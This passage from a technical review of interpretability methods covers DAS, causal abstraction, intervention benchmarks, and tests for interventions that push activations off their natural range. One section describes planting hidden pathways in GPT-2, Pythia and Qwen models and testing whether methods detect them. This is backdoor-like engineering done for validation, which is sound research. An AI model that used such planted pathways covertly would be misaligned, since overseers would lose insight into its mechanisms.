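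Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. The direction only had to make the model give the source's answer, so its success is evidence for no algorithm more interesting than "return the source's answer". It might well fail on any other fact. Wu and colleagues would train on many examples and test on new ones. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) accept part of this criticism and report that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who led the development of DAS and co-wrote the reply, is a co-author of that version.

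But overfitting doesn't explain the name experiment, because its test sentences were new. Overfitting also matters less for the link to editing. A ROME edit changes one fact at a time, so a direction trained on one pair of facts is a reasonable comparison.

### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides accept that the MLP direction changes the output partly through activations that the output matrix normally discards, and that similar directions exist in many MLPs. They disagree about what it means for a network to use a feature. Makelov and colleagues want to know what produces the answer on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues also count causal structure that appears only under intervention, and would find well-supported cases interesting rather than worrying.

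The MLP direction can be used to steer or edit GPT-2's answer, although its effect is weak. It does not explain why GPT-2 normally answers "Mary", because the layer contributes almost no position signal on ordinary inputs. The label "illusion" is justified only when the direction is offered as an explanation of that normal behavior.

Causal abstraction alone can't always separate the two claims. In the three-neuron network, the diagonal direction and the third neuron both have an IIA of 100%, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that several alignments can pass the same set of swaps. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream and checking which components write and read the direction. It is harder to tell whether a swap has used a dormant pathway in models without a known circuit, so Liu and Chen planted such pathways.

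## Learned directions that change the output more than the whole state

Intervening on a learned direction in GPT-2's MLP removed nearly half of the correct name's advantage, but swapping the whole layer removed none of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that much of the effect can come from the objective used to train the direction. In benchmarks, however, a larger effect is often taken as a sign that a method has found the right part of a network.

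### How benchmarks rank the methods

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built 29 tasks from pairs of English sentences. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method proposes a direction, and the benchmark swaps the activation along it from the source sentence into the base sentence. The score is the resulting change in log-odds:

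score = log [P(are) / P(is)] after the swap − log [P(are) / P(is)] before the swap

The benchmark takes the score at the best position in each layer and averages these scores over the layers. In Pythia-1b, an open model with a billion parameters, DAS scored 10.74, a linear probe 3.66, the difference between the two classes' average activations 3.17, and a random direction 0.03. A score of 3.66 corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 39, and a score of 10.74 to multiplying them by about 46,000.

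DAS was the only method that trained on the model's output, so Arora and colleagues added a control that replaced the two answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". After they subtracted the control score, the probe scored highest at 4.24, compared with 3.34 for DAS. DAS also found directions that changed the output of a model that had not yet learned anything.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scores a swap by averaging how often the chosen attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so a large effect alone is not enough. If a swap transfers the continent from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. On entities absent from the training data, swapping the whole state in Llama-2-7B scored 40.5%, sparse autoencoder features 48.6%, and DAS 56.5%. A version of DAS trained on both requirements reached 60.1%,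 but even it couldn't separate a city's country from its language.

The *MIB* benchmark by Mueller and colleagues covers more tasks and mostly measures IIA. These are the average scores over the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
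| A city's continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| A city's country | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

DAS has an advantage here because it trains its directions on what the benchmark measures. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer, since Mueller and colleagues used the same training to select from both. The autoencoder features still did no better than the neurons. They may have been at a disadvantage because an autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so swapping its features can also disturb the rest of the state. Huang and colleagues note this problem for their own autoencoder.

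Only one team entered this part of the 2025 shared task run by Arad and colleagues. Its non-linear variants of DAS raised the scores for city attributes.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

All three benchmarks include whole-state patching as a baseline. In RAVEL and parts of MIB, patching only a learned part of the state should score higher, because replacing the whole state also changes attributes that should stay the same. CausalGym doesn't require other attributes to stay the same, yet DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Swapping only the direction that DAS found changed the output more than swapping the whole state, which is puzzling because the whole state contains that direction.

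Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with a first-order approximation, which treats the output as a linear function of the state. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient, which gives how fast the log-odds change as each coordinate of the state changes. Replacing the whole state changes the log-odds by w·Δ. A swap along a direction d of length 1 adds only (d·Δ)d to the state, so its effect is

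e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

Now take a full set of directions d₁, …, dₙ at right angles to one another. Together, their parts make up the whole change, Δ = (d₁·Δ)d₁ + … + (dₙ·Δ)dₙ. Taking the product of both sides with w gives

w·Δ = e(d₁) + … + e(dₙ)

The effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. One part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the effects of the other parts add up to a negative number.

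For example, suppose the state changes by Δ = (1, 1) and the gradient is w = (2, −1).

| What the swap replaces | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 1) | −1 |
| The direction of Δ, (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| The most effective direction, (0.99, 0.16) | (1.13, 0.18) | 2.08 |

Swapping only the first coordinate changes the output twice as much as swapping the whole state, because the whole-state swap also changes the second coordinate, which partly reverses the effect. Swapping along the most effective direction changes the output slightly more still, by moving the first coordinate 1.13 units when the source input moves it only 1.

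That direction lies halfway between the directions of Δ and w. If θ is the angle between them, Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that

largest effect / whole effect = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The angle in the example is 71.6°, which gives 2.08. If Δ and w pointed the same way, no single direction could change the output more than the whole state does. The formula also holds for an average over many input pairs if all the pairs share one gradient direction, as they nearly do when a task has only two possible answers.

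The training objective determines which effect a method finds within the range that the network and the inputs allow. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so a direction that raises that probability more than the whole state does gets a lower loss.

### Changing only the objective

To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz ran DAS on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the output. The model computes word probabilities from this state alone, using a fixed calculation, so replacing the whole state with the one from the source input produces exactly the source input's output. They call the resulting change in log-odds the total effect, T.

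DAS was trained from the same random starting directions with either cross-entropy or a squared error that penalises any departure from T. In 1,124 combinations of task and model, some direction could exceed T, and training with cross-entropy produced one that did in 1,096 of them. The typical effect of the directions trained with cross-entropy ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T, depending on the model. Directions trained with the squared error typically had an effect within 3% of T. Only the objective differed between the two versions, which is strong evidence that it causes the excess.

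The angle predicted the largest possible effect before training. In tasks with two answers, the median angle was 79.7°, for which the formula gives a maximum of 3.3 times the whole effect. Predictions for individual tasks were typically within 2.1–5.6% of the largest effect that a direct search found. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, whose limit on output scores makes the linear approximation less accurate.

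In 27 of the 28 cases where cross-entropy did not exceed T, the base sentence's answer was "ever", which the model already gave a probability well below 1%. Making such a word even less likely barely improves the cross-entropy, but it keeps raising the log-odds.

Testing on new inputs doesn't always remove the excess, because the excess can be common to all inputs. For indirect object identification, directions trained with cross-entropy still exceeded T on new sentence templates in all thirteen models tested on the version with two names. Tests on inputs less similar to the training data often removed the excess, but mainly because no single direction could exceed T on those inputs.

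### Inside the network

At an earlier layer, patching the whole state at one position usually produces only part of the total effect, because other positions also carry information to the output. A learned direction's effect must then be compared with the measured effect of patching the whole state at that position. To make this reference harder to exceed, Tanyel and Ayvaz also measured how much patching the position adds when they patch one other region of the sentence at the same time, and used the larger of the two effects.

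In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B completes a movie review with "great" or "terrible". The base review contains "sweet" and "cherished", and the source review has "vile" and "hated" in their place. The table gives average effects over 100 pairs as multiples of T. In the last column, the later attention patterns keep their values from the base run.

| Location | Whole state | DAS | DAS with attention fixed |
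|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Copying the whole state of the word "cherished" at layer 10 barely changes the answer, even though DAS appears to show that the word still carries most of the sentiment there. Most of the learned direction's effect at that layer depends on later heads attending more to the word. A head's attention score depends on a product of the same form as e(d), so a direction can raise the score even when the whole change in the state would not. Holding attention fixed makes no difference at the last state, because no attention layers follow it.

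The pattern was similar across 18,221 locations in the six smallest models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even with the help of another region. The typical effect at those locations was small, 0.04 T, but at about a tenth of them it exceeded 0.43 T.

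Another objective removed most of the excess. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used the whole-state effect at each location as the target for the squared error, the learned direction's effect stayed close to that target. Using T as the target did not work inside the network, where the effect at a single position is normally smaller than T. A direction that followed the average change in the state, with no training on the output, also came close to the whole-state effect on the tasks where they could compare the two.

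The matched objective removes a reason to overestimate a direction's importance, but matching the natural effect provides no evidence about what the direction represents. In the two-coordinate example, the directions of Δ and w both have an effect of 1, although they are 71.6° apart.

### CausalGym and the accuracy benchmarks reconsidered

Tanyel and Ayvaz divided CausalGym's published scores by those of whole-state patching. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. The other methods did so in 112 of their 1,740 comparisons.

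They also found an error in CausalGym's code, which swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences. The error affected the 19 of 29 tasks in which the two sentences can differ in length. They corrected it and repeated those tasks on five small models. The score for the difference between class averages rose from 58–78% to 96–98% of the whole-state score, and the probes reached 96–100%. DAS remained first, at 1.9–3.7 times the whole-state score. The published ranking had therefore understated the simpler methods, and DAS's remaining lead was an effect that the whole state does not produce.

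Whole-state patching supports one of CausalGym's main findings about Pythia-1b. The information that a sentence begins with "No" rather than "The" moves through several later words before it helps the model choose between "any" and "some". But DAS also found a large effect at the first word in layers where whole-state patching found almost none. A researcher relying on DAS alone could wrongly conclude that the network still used the first word in those layers.

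Accuracy scores, such as those in RAVEL and MIB, can fail to show that a learned direction changes the output more than the whole state does. If whole-state patching gives the right answer on every pair, a learned direction can't score higher, however much more it changes the odds. But when whole-state patching gets some pairs wrong, a larger effect can turn wrong answers into right ones. At about half of the locations where DAS had the larger effect, it also had significantly higher accuracy. A new method that scores higher than DAS on MIB may therefore have found the variable more precisely, or it may just change the output more.

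### A check for reported effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, with an uncertainty interval. Include one other region if that reveals a larger contribution.
2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
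3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the swap with attention fixed, to find out how the effect reaches the output. For "cherished" at layer 10, the ratio is 8.5, and fixing attention removes 89% of the learned effect. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no further training, so the compute required is not a good reason to omit it.

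A ratio below 1 is not evidence against a direction. For "sweet" at layer 2, the ratio is 0.62, partly because the whole-state figure includes the word's joint contribution with another region.

### What this says about the GPT-2 dispute

The dormant pathway in GPT-2 fits the same geometry. In the two-activation example from that dispute, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 2) are at right angles, so the effect of the whole state is zero, but the effect of the diagonal direction is 1.

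The learned direction in GPT-2's MLP also had a larger effect than its whole state. So did the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as faithful. The check therefore flags both, although independent evidence supports the residual-stream direction.

The check can also miss a disputed direction. In the three-neuron network, the diagonal direction has the same effect as the whole state, so its ratio is 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their check measures the size of an effect and can't identify the variable behind it. They also leave open whether an excess is an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues suggested, hidden causal structure. The check can only determine how much of the effect appears when the network's own state is moved from one run to another.

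### How far the approximation holds

At the last state, the approximation predicted the whole-state effect to within a few percent in the typical task. The main exception was Gemma-2-9B, where the best direction for the test pairs exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks. After Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the limit on the model's output scores, it did not exceed the maximum in any task.

The approximation is less reliable inside the network, where DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 locations, mostly through changes in attention. A researcher therefore can't use the formula to rule out a large excess before training. The comparison with whole-state patching is unaffected, since both effects come from actual runs.

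The sum rule also applies only to directions at right angles. It need not hold for autoencoder features, which overlap, or for non-linear methods, which don't divide the state into directions. Whole-state patching can still serve as a reference for both.

That reference can also mislead when information is spread across positions. Patching one position may have no effect because other positions hold copies of the information, and patching one more region won't help if there are several copies. Patching two positions can also produce more than the total effect. In Pythia-410m, replacing the states at a review's adjective and verb in a middle layer produced about 120% of T, probably because the rest of the network then received a mixture of states that neither review would produce.

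### When parts of a state cancel

A more basic objection is that whole-state patching measures only a net effect. Suppose that the first coordinate in the worked example represents whether a noun is plural, and the second represents another property that always changes with it but pushes the output toward the opposite answer. The plural feature then has a real effect of 2, but the check would attribute half of it to the objective. An objective aimed at matching the whole-state effect would reject the correct direction.

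Tanyel and Ayvaz tested one version of this objection. CausalGym's agreement tasks often change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister", and the change of noun might have pushed the output back. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that changed only the number, but cross-entropy still typically reached 1.20–2.14 T, almost the same as before. Changing only the noun had no effect on average, so the change of noun doesn't explain the excess, although some other property of plural words could.

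They reply that, for locations inside the network, the output receives only the net effect. This is a good answer for claims that a location contributes to the network's normal behaviour, but it is less convincing for claims that a particular feature mediates that behaviour, because two features can both mediate it while pushing the output in opposite directions.

The best test is to find inputs that change one feature and leave the other alone. In the worked example, patching the whole state from a source that changed only the first coordinate would have an effect of 2, which would confirm the learned result without any training. If no such input exists, the network never produces the larger effect by itself, and the swap shows only how it would behave in a state that its inputs don't create.

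## Hidden pathways planted in pretrained language models

An intervention can put a network into a state that none of its inputs would produce. Even an ordinary swap does this if the value it inserts along one direction never occurs with the existing values along the others. If the network then gives the predicted answer, its ordinary mechanism may have produced it, or the unusual state may have activated another pathway. After the dispute over GPT-2's dormant pathway, researchers still had no general way to tell which had happened.

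### How far interventions move a state

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common methods in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added the average difference between two conditions to an activation (mean-difference patching) and replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. They also repeated the Boundless DAS experiment on the price task.

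For each altered state, Grant and colleagues took the natural state that the intervention was supposed to imitate. They compared the two sets using the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the states in one set must move to match the other. If the natural values are 1 and 3 and the altered ones are 1.5 and 4, matching 1 with 1.5 and 3 with 4 requires moves of 0.5 and 1, so the average distance is 0.75. After subtracting a baseline distance between sets of natural states, they found that all three methods had moved states off the natural distribution, even when the model's answers were accurate.

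In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how far sparse autoencoder reconstructions are from real activations. They used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the distance was 1.99, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the figures were 6.91 and 2.60.

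Some divergence from natural states is almost unavoidable. Suppose two features always rise together, so that natural states include (1, 1) and (3, 3). Replacing the first coordinate of (1, 1) with that of (3, 3) gives (3, 1), which never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues prove that swaps always produce natural states only if every combination of coordinate values occurs naturally.

Such mixtures also affect measurements. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares patching a component from input A into a run on input B with patching it from B into a run on A. The two effects differ when the component interacts with the rest of the state. In GPT-2 small, the two effects ranked the attention heads almost identically for subject–verb agreement, where the inputs differ by one word (a correlation of 0.996). For indirect object identification with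 more heavily altered sentences, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Compiled networks hardly test this problem, because the interaction was negligible throughout 99 of 129 Tracr programs.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't undermine the claim that the intervention is meant to support. One example is a change in dimensions that later weights ignore. Another is a change in the size of a feature when later layers use only its sign. If the feature's value is naturally 3 in one context and 1 in another, a swap that puts 1 where 3 belongs creates a new state, but the network still processes the value as positive.

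A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway and so misleads the researcher about the natural mechanism. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes four activations, a, b, c and d, and computes three units:

unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5

unit 2 = b − 0.5

unit 3 = a + b − c − d

The network replaces negative unit values with zero and adds the results. A positive sum means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

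| State | Activations | Units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

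The patch changes the answer to A in both cases. In case 1 it works through unit 3, which is zero for every natural state. In case 2 it works through unit 1, which natural class-A states also use.

Grant and colleagues point out that moving the patched state to the nearest point between the two class-A states removes the effect in case 1, and they take this as confirmation that the divergence caused it. But a point between two natural states need not be natural itself. The correction also removes the success in case 2, which used a natural unit, because the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) in both cases and its sum is zero.

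A hidden pathway can also go undetected until the context changes. In a version of the example with an added class C, the patched state in case 1 still gives A in most contexts, but the answer becomes C when a context signal reaches 0.8. The same signal doesn't produce C from any natural state. An experiment that varied only the patched feature would miss the change to C.

As in the GPT-2 dispute, how much harm a hidden pathway does depends on what researchers claim to have found. In slides for a talk on the work, Grant and colleagues contrast finding "a computational pathway that does X" with finding "the computational pathway that does X". Unit 3 fits only the first description, because it is a pathway to class A that the network doesn't normally use.

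### Training interventions to stay close

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent loss to DAS. For each swap, they average natural states that have the variable values the swap should produce, and use the average as a target:

loss = ½ (distance from the target)² − ½ (cosine similarity to the target)

On the price task, a small weight on this loss reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, applying the loss only within the subspaces that DAS had found, without the usual training on outputs, reduced the distance from natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept IIA above 99%. Across 30 trained alignments, those with less divergence transferred better to new classes.

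The loss penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling them apart. Methods that make steered activations look more natural cannot distinguish the two either. Luo and colleagues add noise to a steered activation and remove it with a model trained on a billion real activations, which makes the output more fluent. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead moves activations along a surface fitted to natural ones. Neither method checks which later computation produced the answer.

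### How to plant a pathway

Liu and Chen made that check possible by planting pathways whose effect they could switch off. They used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". An intervention succeeds if the model gives the source input's answer.

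Each planted unit reads the input x of an MLP two or four layers after the intervention:

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b)

Here u is a fixed direction, and the threshold b is the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, plus a margin. Suppose the largest value is 4, the standard deviation is 1 and the margin is 0.5. The threshold is then 4.5, so the unit outputs zero on every benchmark prompt. If an intervention pushes u·x to 5.5, the unit outputs 1. Liu and Chen set the unit's strength so that an overshoot of this size changes the log-odds of the two answers by about 3, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 20.

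The researchers planted 24 units at a time. Half read directions in which natural states vary a lot, so an exaggerated natural change can activate these units. The rest read directions in which natural states hardly vary. At least half of the 24 units push the answer in an arbitrary direction, so an activated pathway doesn't always help the intervention.

The pathways come in four families, which differ in how they reach the output:

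- **Silent:** new units that write directly to the output and are always zero on benchmark prompts.
- **Hijack:** extra input to one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** extra input spread over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** extra input spread over 128 existing neurons, each held within its natural range, so that only their combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran every intervention with the pathways on and again with them off, then checked whether either of two labels applied. An intervention is pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the final log-odds. It is a wrong-mechanism success if it gives the intended answer only with the pathways on. If the log-odds are 4 with the pathways and 1 without them, only the first label applies, because the answer is the same either way. If they are 4 with the pathways and −1 without them, both labels apply.

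### Whether distance reveals the wrong mechanism

Wrong-mechanism successes might be expected to lie far from ordinary states. Liu and Chen tested a measure of this distance by computing its AUROC, which here is the chance that it ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one. For example, suppose two wrong-mechanism successes have distances of 0.9 and 0.6, and three genuine ones have distances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong-mechanism success has the larger distance in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would score 0.5, and a lower value means that the measure tends to rank genuine successes above wrong-mechanism ones.

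For the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance from a plane fitted to nearby states both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes through the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. Reversing the ranking wouldn't give a reliable test, because the same measures scored 0.47–0.62 on the agreement task in the Pythia models.

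Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. Grant and colleagues had proposed a more causal check, which isolates the unnatural part of the altered state, adds it to other natural states, and tests whether the output changes. Its results ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

These results weaken the common defence that patched activations are close to the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checks for unnatural states in Gemma 3 by comparing each patched activation with the original. The cosine similarity was 0.999 at two neighbouring tokens, but patching one recovered 24.3% of the model's confidence and patching the other recovered none. This difference is evidence that the first token matters, but the high similarity can't show which pathway carried the effect.

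A tool for reward models in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) has the opposite problem. It flags a patch as pernicious if its Mahalanobis distance is above 2 and its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in reward. This rule would also reject an unusual state that had a large effect through the ordinary mechanism.

### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the intervention. They record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while holding every neuron within its range, layer by layer, and measure how much of the decision disappears:

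HPC = (log-odds before clamping − log-odds after clamping) / typical natural log-odds

HPC uses the log-odds of the chosen answer, and a negative result counts as zero. If clamping lowers the log-odds from 4 to −1 and the typical natural value is 2.5, HPC is 5/2.5 = 2. If later layers don't use a change to the state, HPC is zero, however large the change. The test can be run without knowing whether there is a planted pathway.

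The table gives average AUROCs among successful interventions. In the "visible" families (silent, hijack and distributed), single neurons leave their natural range. Projection moves the later activations towards similar natural ones and then clamps them.

| Model and task | Distance from nearby states, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
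| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
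| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Clamping was clearly better than distance when single neurons left their range, but this result is largely built into the test's design. For the silent family, clamping a planted unit to zero is almost the same as switching the pathway off. Liu and Chen therefore treat these families as a sanity check and the in-range family as the real test. In the in-range family, clamping was mostly unreliable. Projection helped in the Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen, but no method worked for gender in Qwen.

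The GPT-2 figures are also uncertain. The score of 1.00 is based on only 24 wrong-mechanism successes. When Liu and Chen repeated one gender experiment on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### How often DAS used the planted pathways

DAS can use a planted pathway as a shortcut to the right answers. Liu and Chen trained a single direction with the pathways in place and recorded what share of its successes were pathway-dominated.

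| Model | Gender, visible | Gender, in-range | Agreement, visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, 81–100% of successes thus ran mainly through pathways that no benchmark prompt activates. In these models, a high IIA would not be evidence about the natural mechanism. However, the figures use the broader label, so they may include successes that would have occurred without the pathways. They also depend on how strong Liu and Chen made the pathways, and can't be used to estimate how often DAS finds such shortcuts in ordinary models.

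The problem also appeared when Liu and Chen trained directions on the unmodified models, added the pathways afterwards, and applied the swaps at 0.2 to 4 times their normal size. For the visible families, the pathways dominated 31–77% of successes on the gender task. Exaggerating a swap can therefore activate a pathway that was absent when the direction was trained.

The next test prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which the state varied most. If the natural signal lies in those directions, any remaining success must come from other directions. In GPT-2, DAS still succeeded on 12–26% of gender examples with visible pathways, and the pathways dominated every success.

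A penalty for unnatural activity in later layers largely corrected ordinary DAS in GPT-2. It cut the pathway-dominated share on the gender task from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. This is good evidence that the natural mechanism was available and that the original objective had steered DAS toward the shortcut. With the restricted search, the penalty left fewer successes, and 92–100% of them were still pathway-dominated. Liu and Chen tried the penalty only on GPT-2.

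### Unmodified models

Such reliance was rare in models without planted pathways. Liu and Chen measured the share of successful interventions with an HPC above 1, meaning that unusual activity supplied more than a typical natural decision. For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, that share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen.

The restricted search was a more demanding test. In Pythia-6.9B, it had success rates of 24–33% when it excluded only one high-variance direction and the original DAS direction, but none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. Liu and Chen take this as a sign that the natural signal extends beyond a few directions. Success outside the expected subspace therefore isn't enough to establish a hidden pathway.

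Qwen2.5-7B provided the only notable candidates. With the same directions excluded, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender had an HPC above 1. All of them came from interventions on the last token at layer 20 and involved normally active neurons that had left their usual range. These successes may have relied on the wrong mechanism. But later layers can react to clamping in ways that exaggerate the loss, and nobody knows Qwen's true mechanism for these tasks.

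The low rates in the other models are evidence only against pathways the test can detect. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes in the visible families but at most 2.6% in the in-range family. If a fifth of all successes in an ordinary model used in-range pathways, the test would flag only about 0.5% of successes, which is within the observed rates.

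The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it doesn't cover pathways through attention or other positions. In the two largest models, it covers only every second one of the later layers. Its natural ranges come from the same templated prompts as the interventions, so neuron activity that looks abnormal there might occur normally on other text.

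## Untrained and tiny networks that fit too many explanations

The planted pathways gave an intervention a second route to the predicted answer inside the network. A flexible enough alignment map can provide such a route itself by doing part of the computation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with unrestricted maps, nearly every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of nearly every network that solves it. Restricting the maps blocks the construction used in the proof but doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In a network with six hidden neurons, tens of thousands of explanations can pass the usual tests.

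### What the theorem assumes

DAS rotates a layer's activations before a swap and reverses the rotation afterwards. The theorem allows any reversible function in place of the rotation, and it has five assumptions:

1. One could list all the possible inputs, as with texts or digital images.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes the network give it, without a tie.
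4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable gets its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes the variables, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, ignoring rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail if a language model's final layer is so narrow that some tokens can never get the highest probability, but the research they cite suggests this is rare in practice.

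### How a map can fit any algorithm

The three-digit addition example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network really adds x and y first, but a researcher claims it adds x and z first. The base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (7, 5, 4). Under this claim, moving the source's x + z into the base should give 7 + 4 + 2 = 13.

The alignment map encodes each input's activations so that every coordinate identifies the whole input. With two coordinates, the base becomes (123, 123) and the source becomes (754, 754). The first coordinate stands for the claimed variable, and the second is spare. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (754, 123).

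No input produces this mixed code, because its two halves are inconsistent. The map can therefore convert it into any activation vector that isn't already in use, including one that makes the network output 13. Another researcher, who claims that the network adds y and z first, could use a map that converts the same code into a vector that makes it output 10.

By the third assumption, at least one activation vector makes the network output 13, and small enough changes to that vector leave the output at 13. Uncountably many vectors therefore produce 13, but there are only countably many mixed codes, so each code can have its own vector and the map stays reversible. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction at each layer, using the spare coordinates to preserve information about earlier variables.

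In this construction, the map does the addition. It takes 7 and 4 from one half of the code and 2 from the other, then looks up an activation for the total. The network only converts that activation into an output. A rotation can't do this, because it can't set the activation for each mixed code independently.

Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

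### Maps that worked on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network to find out what training can achieve. This network splits the coordinates into two halves and repeatedly adds a learned function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same quantities in reverse order undoes the map. Adding layers or widening them makes the map more flexible.

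They began with the equality task from the original DAS experiments, in which the network answers yes if both pairs of objects match or if neither does. With rotations, IIA for the two algorithms that use comparisons fell sharply by the third layer, as it had in the original study. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network holds the comparisons. On a randomly initialised network, the most flexible map still reached more than 80% IIA on held-out pairs.

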